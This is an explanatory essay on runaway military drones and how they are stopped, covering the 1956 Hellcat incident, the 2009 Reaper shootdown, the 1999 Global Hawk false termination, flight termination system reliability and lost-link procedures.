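The Scorpion was a night fighter. Its radar tracked the target and its computer calculated where to aim, so the crew could attack a bomber they couldn't see. The designers had built the system for jet bombers flying at about the speed of sound, and Pageant reported that it could not calculate properly for a target as slow as the Hellcat. In later retellings, the crews tried to fire automatically several times, but a design flaw kept the rockets from launching. In both versions, the pilots ended up aiming by eye without optical sights, which the Air Force had removed when it fitted the radar system.

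The difference in speed left the Scorpion crews little time to aim. Their jets weighed almost 20 tons and had to fly fast to avoid stalling. A jet flying at, say, 700 km/h gains 114 metres every second on a drone flying at 290 km/h. A pilot who starts one kilometre behind has less than nine seconds to aim, fire and turn away before hitting the drone or flying through its debris.

Each pilot made ten passes and broke off seven because the angle was awkward, there might be people below, or the approach felt wrong. On the other three, each fired salvos usually given as 42, 32 and 30 rockets. Hurliman claimed a hit on the drone's wing and Einstein a possible hit on its belly tank, but the Los Angeles Times found that neither had hit it. The Air Force suggested that the pilots had fired from so close that the rockets had no time to arm. That could explain why one or two hits did no damage, but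 the other 200 or so rockets missed the drone.

Sending a second Scorpion doubled the number of rockets without adding an independent safeguard. Both jets had the same radar system and no ordinary gunsight, so a common-cause failure defeated both. One jet with an ordinary gunsight would probably have been more useful than another Scorpion of this type. The Air Force had such aircraft, including all its day fighters and some of its Scorpions.

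The Air Force argued that the situation was unrealistic, because the drone was too slow and the pilots were working outside the normal air defence system. This is a fair excuse for the two pilots but a poor one for the planners, since the Navy had foreseen a runaway target clearly enough to put guns on the mother plane. Apparently nobody had checked whether the nearby interceptors could shoot one down if those guns missed.

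### Where the rockets and the drone came down

Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that misses its target at 30,000 feet takes about 43 seconds to fall to the ground. If it is moving forward at 1,000 km/h when it starts to fall, it lands 12 km further on. The crews therefore needed empty ground well ahead of them, along the line of fire. The Navy gave Einstein a bearing it considered safe, but the country ahead was less empty than it looked from the air.

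The first rockets started a fire north of Castaic that burned 50 to 75 acres. Others fell near Newhall and ignited oil sumps and 75 to 100 acres of Placerita Canyon, where the flames came within 100 yards (90 metres) of a factory that made munitions and rocket fuel. The largest fire burned about 350 acres near Soledad Canyon. These figures, from Cougar News, add up to about 500 acres (200 hectares), slightly more than the fire department's total of 435 acres (176 hectares) and about half the 1,000 acres given in some retellings. Five hundred firefighters brought the fires under control the following afternoon.

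The crews fired their last rockets as the drone headed for the desert town of Palmdale. Nobody was hurt, but a fragment came through Edna Carlson's front window while she was at home with her six-year-old son, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and landed in a kitchen cupboard. Fragments pierced another house and narrowly missed a visitor. A rocket hit the road in front of a car carrying Larry Kempton and his mother, breaking the windscreen and bursting a tyre. In Placerita Canyon, fragments wrecked a truck shortly after its two occupants had left it.

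Searchers had found only 13 rockets by nightfall. Five days after the incident, 175 were still missing, and the Air Force warned that a slight jolt could set off any that had not yet exploded.

The Hellcat ran out of fuel at about two o'clock, a few minutes after the last salvo. It spiralled down, cut through power lines, dug its right wingtip into the sand and broke up in the desert east of Palmdale. In 1997 two wreck hunters, Peter Merlin and Tony Moore, followed the power lines until they saw spliced cables, and found the remains about eight miles (13 km) from the town.

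The attempt to stop the drone caused all the damage except that to the power lines. Leaving it alone would have been better, though commanders could not have known that when they decided. At 290 km/h the drone covered 13 km in less than three minutes, so with slightly less fuel it might have come down in Palmdale.

But every rocket that missed was certain to land, while the drone might not have hit the town. A commander who considered only where the drone might crash would have left out the larger danger. If each of the 208 rockets endangered just 100 square metres, a hypothetical figure, together they endangered 20,800 square metres, about 21 times the 0.001 square kilometres (1,000 square metres) assumed earlier as the lethal area of a falling combat aircraft.

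### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

The second case involved an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. A pilot in the United States was steering it by satellite. It was not flying in a test range, and no range safety officer was there to end the flight. The Mail & Guardian's *Reaper drones bring remote control death* (2010) reported that it was carrying its full load of weapons, which for a Reaper could mean four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound (227 kg) bombs.

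U.S. Air Forces Central announced the loss within hours in *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), which the U.S. Air Force also published as *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. According to the announcement, operators had lost "positive control" and the drone had stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed aircraft then "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9" in a remote northern area, though the Air Force did not mention a missile. The drone hit a mountainside at about 5:30 am, with no reports of harm to civilians or their property.

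Its spokesman, Captain Frank Hartnett, gave more detail. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes him as saying that the order was "only made after exhausting all options to establish positive control". Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains that, for the Air Force, positive control means that operators can connect to the aircraft and send it commands. Hartnett did not list the options that the operators had tried, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were. An F-15E, a two-seat fighter, had fired one Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. Smithsonian magazine called this the first time a human pilot had needed to shoot down an errant drone. That claim is consistent with the events of 1956 only because the pilots over California failed to bring their drone down.

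### How control came back

Ten months later WikiLeaks released some 92,000 classified reports from the war. *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a New York Times article on those reports by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, gave more detail. The Reaper had lost its satellite link over southern Afghanistan, and its pilot tried repeatedly to reconnect. As a last resort, commanders ordered the F-15E to destroy the $13 million drone before it reached Tajikistan, and ground controllers picked an unpopulated area for the shot. The missile destroyed the drone's engine.

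Then the satellite link came back. After the missile strike, the drone had no engine and was certain to crash, but it still had its wings and at least some working controls. Its operators used the normal controls to steer it into a remote mountainside.

The evidence for this sequence is thinner than the number of articles repeating it suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the fighter came from Bagram, the large American base north of Kabul, but otherwise follows the New York Times. The Mail & Guardian carried an article from the Guardian, which had access to the same leaked files. That version has the fighter shooting the drone down a short distance from the border and does not mention a restored link. The New York Times account is still credible, because its reporters had the files and no obvious reason to invent such a detail. It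 is also consistent with the official statement.

Nobody has publicly explained why the link returned just then. It may have been a coincidence. The hit may have tilted the aircraft so that its antenna pointed at the satellite again, or the loss of the engine may have interrupted the power supply and made a frozen radio restart. No published evidence favours any of these guesses.

### The missing accident report

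The Air Force promised that a board would investigate. Boards did report publicly on other drones lost over Afghanistan that year. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) covers a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, that lost contact in May 2009. The findings came out in September, although nobody had found the wreck. A second Predator crashed nine days before the Reaper. Five months later, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2010) attributed that crash to a mechanical failure.

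There appears to be no public equivalent for the Reaper. Drone Wars UK, a British group that records military drone crashes, lists the loss under "lost link" and cites only a press report, although it links to Air Force investigations of many other American losses. "Lost link" describes what happened without giving a cause. The board's report may be classified, or the Air Force may have decided that it did not need to publish one for an aircraft it had shot down itself.

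Without a published finding, nobody outside the military can say why the drone kept flying towards the border. A Reaper that loses its link should follow its lost-link plan. Either the plan did not start, the aircraft could not follow it, or someone had entered a bad route. Keeping a fighter on standby would not fix any of these faults, each of which needs a different repair.

### Time, distance and the ground below

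| | California, 1956 | Afghanistan, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unarmed target, about 290 km/h | Armed Reaper, about 300 km/h |
| Fighters' base | Oxnard, about 8 km from the launch site | Bagram, roughly 250 km from the Tajik border |
| Weapons used | 200 machine-gun rounds, then 208 unguided rockets | One heat-seeking missile |
| Ground below | Canyons, oil fields and the edge of a town | Uninhabited mountains |
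| Time limit | Fuel, which lasted almost two and a half hours | The border, perhaps two hours or more away |
| Source of the order | Both "in the air and on the ground" | Unnamed commanders |
| What ended the flight | Empty fuel tanks | A missile hit, then a deliberate crash |

The Reaper's speed is a reasonable figure, but it comes from StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), a weak source that puts the shootdown in the wrong part of the country. The two-hour figure is only a rough estimate. If the Reaper lost its link near Kandahar, in the south, it had some 700 km to fly to the border, which would take about two hours and 20 minutes at 300 km/h.

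Getting the fighter into position took up part of that time. An F-15E flying at a hypothetical 900 km/h needs about 17 minutes to cover 250 km. If it takes another ten minutes to get off the ground, the drone flies more than 130 km in those 27 minutes. To stop the drone at the border, a commander would have had to send the fighter while the drone was still that far inside Afghanistan, and earlier still to allow time for aiming and a second shot. The order to fire could wait until the fighter was in position, and the operators could keep trying to restore the link while the fighter was on its way.

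Over California, waiting had a fair chance of making the crash safer, because the drone was drifting towards the desert and would stop being a danger once it ran out of fuel, whereas over Afghanistan, waiting brought an armed drone closer to a foreign country. The Americans fired before it crossed the border, unlike the Russian pilot who shot down the Okhotnik about 20 km beyond the front.

In Afghanistan the controllers could choose where to shoot the drone down because its route crossed high mountains where hardly anyone lived. Not every runaway drone flies over such empty land. Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database* lists a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-built armed drone, as "shot down after control lost" in Kyiv on 4 May 2023.

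### A fighter in range can still fail

The 1956 case shows that a fighter can catch a runaway drone and still be unable to stop it. It is less useful for estimating how often this happens, because the Scorpion crews had unguided rockets, no sights and a radar system that could not handle their target. No modern fighter has that combination of problems. The Sidewinder fired in 2009 steered itself after launch, so the Reaper's low speed hardly mattered. A guided missile also destroyed the Okhotnik, but two successes are too few to give a reliable rate, and the public may never hear of any misses.

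A fighter's weapons are designed for particular targets, so an escort could again be poorly armed against a runaway drone, as in 1956. Designers of stealthy combat drones deliberately reduce the engine heat and radar echo that heat-seeking and radar-guided missiles need, which could make a friendly escort's missiles less reliable too. A test team that counts on an escort fighter should therefore check the fighter's weapon against that particular drone, at the speed and height it will fly. The Air Force and Navy could have run such a check with a Scorpion and a Hellcat under normal control at any time before August 1956.

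### Control can return after the order to fire

The Reaper is the only one of these drones known to have come back under control, and that was after the missile hit it. Waiting a little longer would have helped only if the link was about to return anyway. If the explosion restored the link, for example by restarting the radio, then without the missile the drone would have flown into Tajikistan with its weapons. The missing accident report might have shown which happened.

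The commanders had no way of knowing whether the link was about to return. Repeated attempts to restore it had failed, perhaps for two hours, and they had a fixed line that the drone must not cross. In 1956, the Hellcat's operators never regained control in nearly two and a half hours. Given what the commanders knew, firing over empty mountains was defensible, though one incident cannot settle the wider question of when to destroy a runaway drone.

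The incident shows why it helps to keep a drone's crew at the controls even after a fighter has fired on it. Whatever restored the link, the Reaper's crew could use it as soon as it came back because they were still at their controls when the missile hit. If they had given up once the fighter fired, the crippled drone would have glided down with its bombs wherever its last heading took it.

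## Destruction by radio command: cruise missiles, target drones and the Global Hawk lost in 1999

Test ranges prefer to fit drones with a flight termination system, which the range safety officer can trigger by radio to destroy the aircraft. A fighter would have to catch a runaway drone before firing, and might then miss. However, a termination command sent by mistake can destroy a working aircraft. This happened to a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, on 29 March 1999, while staff at a different range were testing their own equipment.

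### From the command to the crash

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025) contains the current American rules. They cover rockets, missiles and aircraft, and apply whenever a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system.

Range safety staff operate a console on the ground, and the team whose aircraft is flying may not trigger anything without their approval. When the range safety officer decides to end the flight, the console sends a coded command to a transmitter. An antenna on the aircraft picks up the signal and passes it to a separate receiver with its own battery. The receiver must recognise an arming command and then a second command that ends the flight. Its output goes directly to the device that terminates the flight, so a frozen flight computer cannot block it.

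Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the action. A jet flying at 720 km/h covers 50 metres in that time. People take much longer: if the officer needs ten seconds to read the display and decide, the jet flies another 2 km. The Council tells ranges to count that time as well. The standard also requires termination to be irrevocable.

Cutting the engine may not keep an aircraft inside the range, because an aircraft with working wings can glide. Suppose a jet glides ten metres forward for every metre it sinks, a hypothetical but ordinary figure. If it loses its engine at a height of 10 km, it travels 100 km before it reaches the ground. The jet described earlier, 60 km from the edge of its range, would cross the edge with its engine off. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires termination to leave a remotely piloted aircraft unstable and unable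 to glide.

A radio command can end a flight by driving the control surfaces to positions that force the aircraft into a spin or a steep dive. The Council notes that this may be preferable to explosives for aircraft. An explosive charge works even if a control surface has jammed, because it breaks up the airframe, but ground crews have to work next to it before every flight. A parachute can save the aircraft, but it drifts with the wind as it descends. If the parachute opens at 3 km and the aircraft sinks at 7 metres per second, a wind of 10 metres per second carries it more than 4 km.

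### When the command signal disappears

A failed receiver cannot pass on any command, so designers have to choose in advance what the termination system does when it loses its signal. If the system does nothing, the range safety officer cannot stop a runaway aircraft whose receiver has failed. If it ends the flight, a few seconds of interference can destroy a working aircraft.

The Range Commanders Council requires an aircraft without an autopilot to come down inside the area the range has cleared if it loses its control link. An aircraft with an autopilot need only stay within that area if it loses a dedicated termination link, which allows a milder response. According to Norris, who reported on the crash for Flight International, the Global Hawk lost in 1999 was supposed to return and land by itself if a constant monitoring signal stopped.

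Where the designers do choose termination, they usually use a timer to distinguish a brief interruption from a real loss of signal. The Council requires them to set it according to the vehicle's performance. At 720 km/h, the jet flies 2 km before a ten-second timer expires and 12 km before a one-minute timer does. The range has to add that distance to the empty strip inside its boundary. A shorter timer saves space but leads to the destruction of more healthy aircraft, since a wing can briefly come between the antenna and the transmitter in an ordinary turn. The standard allows for such blind spots by requiring the specified signal strength over only 95 per cent of the sphere around the aircraft.

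Two receivers can make the timer less dangerous if engineers connect them so that each one, while it has a good signal and enough power, prevents the other from ending the flight automatically. The aircraft then comes down automatically only if both receivers lose signal or power, but the range safety officer can still send a command through either one. On an aircraft with a separate control link, the automatic response can also be delayed until that link is lost too. The Council warns designers to look for faults that would keep the equipment from detecting a lost link.

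A failing battery poses the same problem but leaves less time, because the system needs power to act. The fail-safe circuit has to trigger before the falling voltage disables the other parts. If a component can survive a power dip of one millisecond, the circuit must act after half a millisecond.

This arrangement makes a weak battery less dangerous to the public, so the Range Commanders Council lets ranges relax some requirements for the parts that a fail-safe protects. In return, the test team has to estimate how often the fail-safe might destroy a working aircraft, accept that loss and show that it would not endanger people.

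### What a reliability of 0.999 means

The Range Commanders Council requires the system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This means it should fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts, based on evidence that a less reliable system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing.

Suppose engineers wanted to prove this by trials alone. A system that works exactly 999 times in 1,000 gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. The engineers need enough trials to push that probability below 0.05:

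**n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2**

At least 2,995 trials would be needed, all without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 4,740. Each trial with an explosive charge uses up the charge, and a full trial in the air also destroys an aircraft. No uncrewed fighter programme could afford even a fraction of that many trials.

Designers therefore base their case for reliability on how they build and test the system. Under RCC 319, a range considers the reliability requirement met if the system complies with the design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system passes confidence tests before the flight. The US launch regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same reliability figure and required a statistically valid model that accounted for every component and for storage and handling.

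The component tests are meant to expose weaknesses by putting a few samples through harsh conditions. A typical electronic component has to survive 24 temperature cycles between −34°C and 71°C and shocks at least twice as strong as any expected in flight. For a vehicle that has flown fewer than three times, engineers add 11°C to the predicted temperature range because their models may be wrong. The units that will fly go through milder tests for manufacturing defects. If the manufacturer stops production for more than three years, a new sample has to pass the harsher tests.

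Redundancy provides much of the remaining assurance. A system might have two identical channels, each with its own receiver and battery, and either able to end the flight. Ninety-nine trials of one channel without a failure support a reliability of 0.97 at 95 per cent confidence. If the channels fail independently, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases, giving the pair a reliability of 0.9991. Demonstrating 0.999 by trials alone would take 2,995 without a failure, so redundancy greatly reduces the testing needed, provided the assumption of independence holds.

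When such an argument fails, it is usually because the two channels do not fail independently. If one channel failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a shared cable or the same software error, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.0037. That is almost four times the permitted figure, and adding a third identical channel would hardly help. The Council therefore asks for separate cables and power sources, and for components mounted as far apart as possible and facing different ways. It also asks for independent reviewers to check the software for any single error that could disable both channels or set them off.

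As an exception to these rules, an aircraft with an autopilot may have only one independent termination path if the operators can also end the flight through the normal control link. The same exception covers full-scale target drones converted from old fighters. The independent path has priority, and the control link must not be able to override it or cause it to fail. This gives the range two different radio routes, which probably share fewer weaknesses than two copies of one receiver, though both may still depend on the same control surfaces to make the aircraft fall.

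### Radio control from an accompanying aircraft

A crewed aircraft can also carry the transmitter. The US Navy's Regulus, a jet-powered cruise missile of the 1950s, could take steering commands from an aircraft flying with it. A mother plane was also supposed to steer the Hellcat drone that flew out of control in 1956. An airborne controller stays close to the test vehicle, so hills and distance do not cut off the signal.

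A crew can steer a missile back towards the range only while its engine, autopilot and control surfaces work. A separate termination receiver lets the crew bring the missile down even if those systems fail.

### The Global Hawk over China Lake

The Global Hawk carries no weapons, so it is not a combat aircraft, but test ranges protect the public from armed and unarmed uncrewed aircraft in the same way. The second Global Hawk built was due to fly from Edwards Air Force Base in California on Friday, 26 March 1999. The flight had to be called off, and Teledyne Ryan, the manufacturer running the tests, decided to try again on Monday.

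About 20 minutes after take-off, the Global Hawk was at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) when it rolled onto its back, shut down its engine and set its controls for a spin. It also erased its classified data, according to Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers*, a short item in Time magazine. The Air Force's first statement, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999), reported that the aircraft crashed on the Edwards range at about 10:14 am and that no one was injured. The Air Force later said the crash was on the neighbouring Navy range at China Lake. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) reports that there was no fire because the aircraft had dumped its fuel from the wingtips.

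The crew of an F-16 chase plane reportedly kept shouting "pull up, pull up" over the radio, according to the Air Force Center for Systems Engineering's *Global Hawk Systems Engineering Case Study*. Nobody could make the Global Hawk pull up, because its designers had deliberately provided no way to cancel a termination command.

The command had come from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where staff preparing for the Global Hawk's first military exercise were testing the termination command they would need for it. *Innovative Development*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that the staff did not know a Global Hawk was flying over China Lake (Drezner and Leonard, 2002). The Air Force's official account of December 1999 confirms that the aircraft received a test signal from outside the area in which its own range had coordinated radio frequencies.

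The signal could reach the Global Hawk because the aircraft was flying so high. Over level ground, the line of sight from a transmitter to an aircraft extends about 3.57 × √*h* kilometres, where *h* is the aircraft's height in metres. That is about 400 km at 12,500 metres but only 113 km at 1,000 metres. Norris put the source of the signal more than 250 km away, so it would probably not have reached a low-flying drone.

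The two ranges had followed rules written for aircraft that could not receive signals from the other range. The Air Force required daily coordination only within a frequency area, and the ranges were in separate areas (Flight International, 2000). Drezner and Leonard called this an Air Force-wide problem because the procedures were not designed for an autonomous aircraft flying so high.

Notice of the rescheduled flight may also have been mishandled. The incident report faulted Ryan for failing to give the required notice. Some participants told the RAND researchers that Ryan had given it, but that the person who normally handled frequency coordination at Edwards was on leave. These accounts are hard to reconcile from outside. An Air Force spokesman quoted by the Associated Press (1999) said that no one was to blame. Even proper notice to Edwards might not have reached Nellis, because the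 rules did not require the two areas to coordinate.

Accounts also conflict over what happened at the receiver, though not over where the command came from. According to the Associated Press, the investigation board said that the aircraft climbed so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and switched to the next strongest one, from Nellis. Norris, who had interviewed the manufacturer's programme manager, wrote that a turn had briefly cut off a signal that would have kept the termination system from acting. But Flight International later reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight, in which case the aircraft had no termination signal from Edwards to lose.

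The crash cost about $45 million and destroyed the programme's only complete set of sensors. According to the Air Force Center for Systems Engineering, this was the last flight on which the Global Hawk was due to carry the independent termination receiver. The aircraft also had an internal termination system. Engineers removed the independent receiver from the remaining aircraft, and flights resumed on 18 May.

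Drezner and Leonard observed that no human, aboard or on the ground, was in a position to disregard the false command. A pilot in the cockpit would have noticed that nothing was wrong with the aircraft. But an operator who can cancel a false termination command can also cancel a necessary one, by mistake or in the hope of saving the aircraft. Letting the operator override the range safety officer would weaken the one safeguard meant to work when the operator's judgement or equipment has failed. It makes more sense to stop a false command before the receiver accepts it.

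### Making the command harder to mistake

Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash* concluded that unencrypted signals endanger drones more the higher they fly. The Air Force asked for a study of encrypted termination links, and NASA's inspector general pressed for something similar. A second accident added to the pressure. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that an inadvertent destruct action ended an Army missile's flight on 9 November 2001, about 55 seconds after launch.

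A study for the replacement began in April 2000, according to *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011). Engineers finished testing prototypes in January 2004, and NASA and the Air Force accepted the ground system for use in March 2010. The first flight with production equipment followed that July, more than 11 years after the Global Hawk crash.

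Encryption lets a receiver reject signals that lack the right key. Encryption alone would not have saved the Global Hawk, because the staff at Nellis were testing a real command for that type of aircraft, and the receiver would have accepted it if both ranges had used the same key. Each aircraft or mission needs its own key, and the range has to load the right one.

By March 2011 the new system had completed about 80 operations without a failure, half of them on the ground. If each counts as an independent trial, this record supports a reliability of only about 0.963 at 95 per cent confidence, or 0.928 if only the flights are counted. These figures are generous, because an operation in which the system stays ready but is never needed is a weaker test than a real termination. The case for 0.999 therefore depended on design rules and component tests.

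### Target drones and the charge left in the wreck

A genuine termination command worked on 8 September 2004, after a QF-4E, an old Phantom fighter converted into a remotely piloted target, exceeded its flight limits over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and stalled. The controller and the autopilot both tried to recover it and failed. The controller then sent the command, and the drone came down in two pieces, according to Air Force Print News' *Officials release QF-4 drone accident report*. Nobody was hurt.

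Operators at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida destroyed another QF-4 on 10 July 2013 as it returned from a routine mission over the Gulf of Mexico. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they triggered its charge "for safety considerations", which leaves unclear what had gone wrong.

A week later, at 8:25 am on 17 July, a third QF-4 crashed and burned on the drone runway at Tyndall during take-off. It was carrying a small explosive charge whose condition nobody knew. The base's first statement, 325th Fighter Wing's *Unmanned QF-4 Crash at Tyndall*, said that officials had closed the nearby Highway 98 and expected to keep it closed for up to 24 hours. U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned drone crashes at Tyndall* (2013) said that the charge's short-life battery would be fully depleted after a day.

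The first statements attributed the closure to both the fires and the charge. When the road reopened between the base and the town of Mexico Beach, an officer quoted in the 325th Fighter Wing's *Highway 98 Reopens* mentioned only the charge. None of these statements suggests that the charge caused the crash.

Crews had reason to stay away from this wreck because the termination system had its own battery. A separate battery makes the system dependable in flight, but it could also keep the system live after the rest of the aircraft had lost power, and crews could not assume that the crash had disconnected it. A system that only moves the control surfaces leaves no explosive charge in the wreckage. The Global Hawk fell from 12 km instead of crashing on a runway, but its wreck lay on a closed range and did not burn. Designers who choose explosives for a drone that takes off beside a public road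 also have to plan for the charge that may remain in the wreckage after a crash.

### Missed commands and false ones

A termination system can fail by missing a real command or by acting on a false one. Measures against one kind of failure often make the other more likely. Take hypothetical channels that each miss 3 per cent of real commands and each act falsely once in 1,000 flights. If all failures are independent, the way in which engineers connect the channels gives very different results:

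| Arrangement | Real commands missed | False terminations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 30 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Two channels, either can act | 0.9 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 flights |
| Two channels, both must agree | 59 in 1,000 | 1 in a million flights |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 2.6 in 1,000 | 3 in a million flights |

Only the pair in which either channel can act alone meets the target of 0.999, but it also destroys the most healthy aircraft. Three channels would be a better compromise, but they would meet the target only if each missed no more than about 1.8 per cent of real commands, and a small drone may not have room for a third.

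False terminations also have more chances to happen, because they can occur on any flight, while the system can miss a real command only when somebody needs to send one. If a command is needed on one flight in 100, the pair in which either channel can act misses about nine real commands in a million flights but destroys about 2,000 healthy aircraft. The reliability figure that RCC 319 sets at 0.999 covers missed commands and does not measure how often the system destroys healthy aircraft.

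The Range Commanders Council deliberately guards more strictly against missed terminations than against false ones. It allows no single fault that could disable the termination system while the range is responsible for the flight, but it accepts some that could trigger the system, provided that triggering it would not endanger people and the test team formally accepts the risk to its aircraft. This is sensible over an empty range, where a missed termination may kill people and a false one only costs money.

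Accidental termination is a greater concern when people are aboard or underneath. NASA (2023) warned that termination units developed for uncrewed vehicles lacked the protection against accidental firing that a crewed rocket needs. Its checklist for crewed vehicles includes arming the system only when firing is imminent and ensuring that two faults cannot set it off. An uncrewed fighter has no crew to protect, but a false termination over a town or close beside a crewed aircraft could still kill people.

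More channels would not have saved the Global Hawk either. Two or three identical receivers would all have received the command from Nellis and responded in the same way. The independence assumed in the table does not hold when the fault is in the signal. A useful second check has to depend on something other than the signal, such as the aircraft's position.

Some newer systems use position as the main trigger, comparing navigation data with limits stored aboard and ending the flight without a command from the ground. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes how launch operators are gradually adopting them for rockets. A system that accepts no radio commands cannot be triggered by another range's test signal, though a false position or a wrongly entered boundary could still set it off. The Range Commanders Council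 allows such a system to replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

An automatic system can also trigger destruction correctly and still end the flight too late. When SpaceX's Starship rocket went off course in April 2023, its onboard system issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired, but O'Callaghan (2023) reported in *Termination shock* that the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay". A rocket is much larger than a combat drone and breaks up differently, but a test on a drone could likewise confirm that the charge fires without confirming that the aircraft then falls where expected.

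## Aircraft that must carry out their own emergency plan: Fire Scout, X-47B and Reaper

Larger uncrewed aircraft usually carry a lost-link plan, because terminating a flight when the signal is lost can destroy a healthy aircraft. Some need the plan often. According to Breaking Defense (2011), a Pentagon tester counted missions of the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone as incomplete if the link dropped out for five minutes in five hours. Rear Admiral William Shannon rejected that standard, which suggests that such gaps were not rare.

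### The steps of a lost-link plan

Emergency plans vary between aircraft. In a NASA paper on emergency procedures for drones, Fern noted that American operators agreed a procedure with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each aircraft and mission, and that aircraft did not always do what their crews expected. The steps usually come in a similar order, but each can fail in a different way.

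The plan starts with a timer, which runs when commands stop reaching the aircraft. If commands resume before the timer runs out, the aircraft carries on as before. The flight computer can detect only the loss of the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft. The downlink carries flight data and pictures back to the crew. If only the downlink fails, the crew loses the data and pictures but the aircraft still receives commands, so the crew may have to switch off its own transmitter to start the plan.

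Meanwhile the crew tries to reconnect, for example through a backup radio or another ground station. Climbing can help, because going from 600 to 3,000 metres extends the aircraft's line of sight over level ground from about 87 km to about 196 km. A climb requires engine power, a correct height reading and clear airspace above. Other plans make the aircraft circle, which keeps it from straying but does not bring it out from behind a hill that blocks the signal.

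If contact does not return, the aircraft flies to a point its operators chose as safe. It needs to know its own position to get there, so jamming that breaks the link and also corrupts satellite navigation can send it off course. A straight route home may cross flat desert at the start of a flight but a mountain an hour later, so crews send the aircraft new plans as it moves.

An aircraft can fail to receive a new emergency plan, as happened before a Reaper accident in 2017. A crew at the airfield took over the aircraft from a distant crew and tried to send it a new plan, but U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that the plan had not transferred. Interference from another Reaper, which was transmitting at high power on the ground, then cut off the downlink during the final approach. About a minute later, the crew followed its procedure and cut the uplink, and the aircraft carried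 out the distant crew's old plan.

The plan ends with a landing if the aircraft can land itself and the runway is free. Otherwise the aircraft may circle until its fuel runs low and then crash deliberately at a site the planners chose because nobody lives there. It still needs good navigation and enough fuel to reach the site.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout, which weighs 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg), was a reconnaissance aircraft in 2010, though the U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* for that year mentions new funding for studies on arming it. On 2 August 2010, one was on a test flight from the Navy's Patuxent River base in Maryland. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an outlying part of the base. According to FlightGlobal (2010),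 its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off.

Under its lost-link plan, the Fire Scout should have returned to the airfield at once and landed. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman, Commander Danny Hernandez, as saying, "That did not happen as planned." Instead the helicopter flew 23 miles (37 km) to the north and north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy's figure is the distance flown, not the distance inside the restricted airspace. The helicopter stayed about 40 miles (64 km) from the capital.

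The Navy told reporters that the operators were out of contact with the helicopter for about 20 minutes, while Security Magazine gives half an hour. If 20 minutes is right, the helicopter averaged about 111 km/h and at that speed would have needed another 35 minutes to reach Washington.

Part of the emergency routine did work. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that the helicopter's transponder sent air traffic controllers the code for lost communications, so the software had probably detected the loss and failed at a later step. The article also reported that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine.

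In its statement, the Navy mentioned only "a software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft not to follow its programmed procedures, and Shannon spoke of a "software logic flaw". The explanation involving the late command comes from a press report, not an official finding, but it is plausible. Software could reasonably treat any incoming command as a sign that the link had returned, and cancel the emergency plan. If the link then failed again at once, the helicopter might be left without a plan or an operator.

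Testers could easily miss such a flaw. If it appeared only when a command arrived within one particular tenth of a second, and one command got through at a random time each minute during a patchy link, the flaw would show up in one link loss out of 600. A team that simulated 100 link losses would have an 85 per cent chance of missing it, and would need about 1,800 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The Navy's spokesman told CBS News that the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, which was true but weak evidence about a fault this rare.

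The operators regained control by switching to another ground station and brought the helicopter back to Webster Field. Since the second station could reach it, the helicopter's receiver was evidently working by then, and the original fault may well have been on the ground. The Navy did not explain in its statements why the link failed.

### What the air defence commander considered

Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was responsible for US air defence, was watching from his operations centre. He later told reporters that the military could either let the helicopter run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field" or shoot it down, which he did not want to do over a populated area. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) called the dilemma unprecedented, although commanders had faced much the same one over California in 1956.

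F-16 fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control, but Winnefeld said that the military was "not close" to shooting the helicopter down. Both could be true, because sending a fighter early lets the military shoot later without committing it to do so, as in the interception of the Reaper over Afghanistan the year before.

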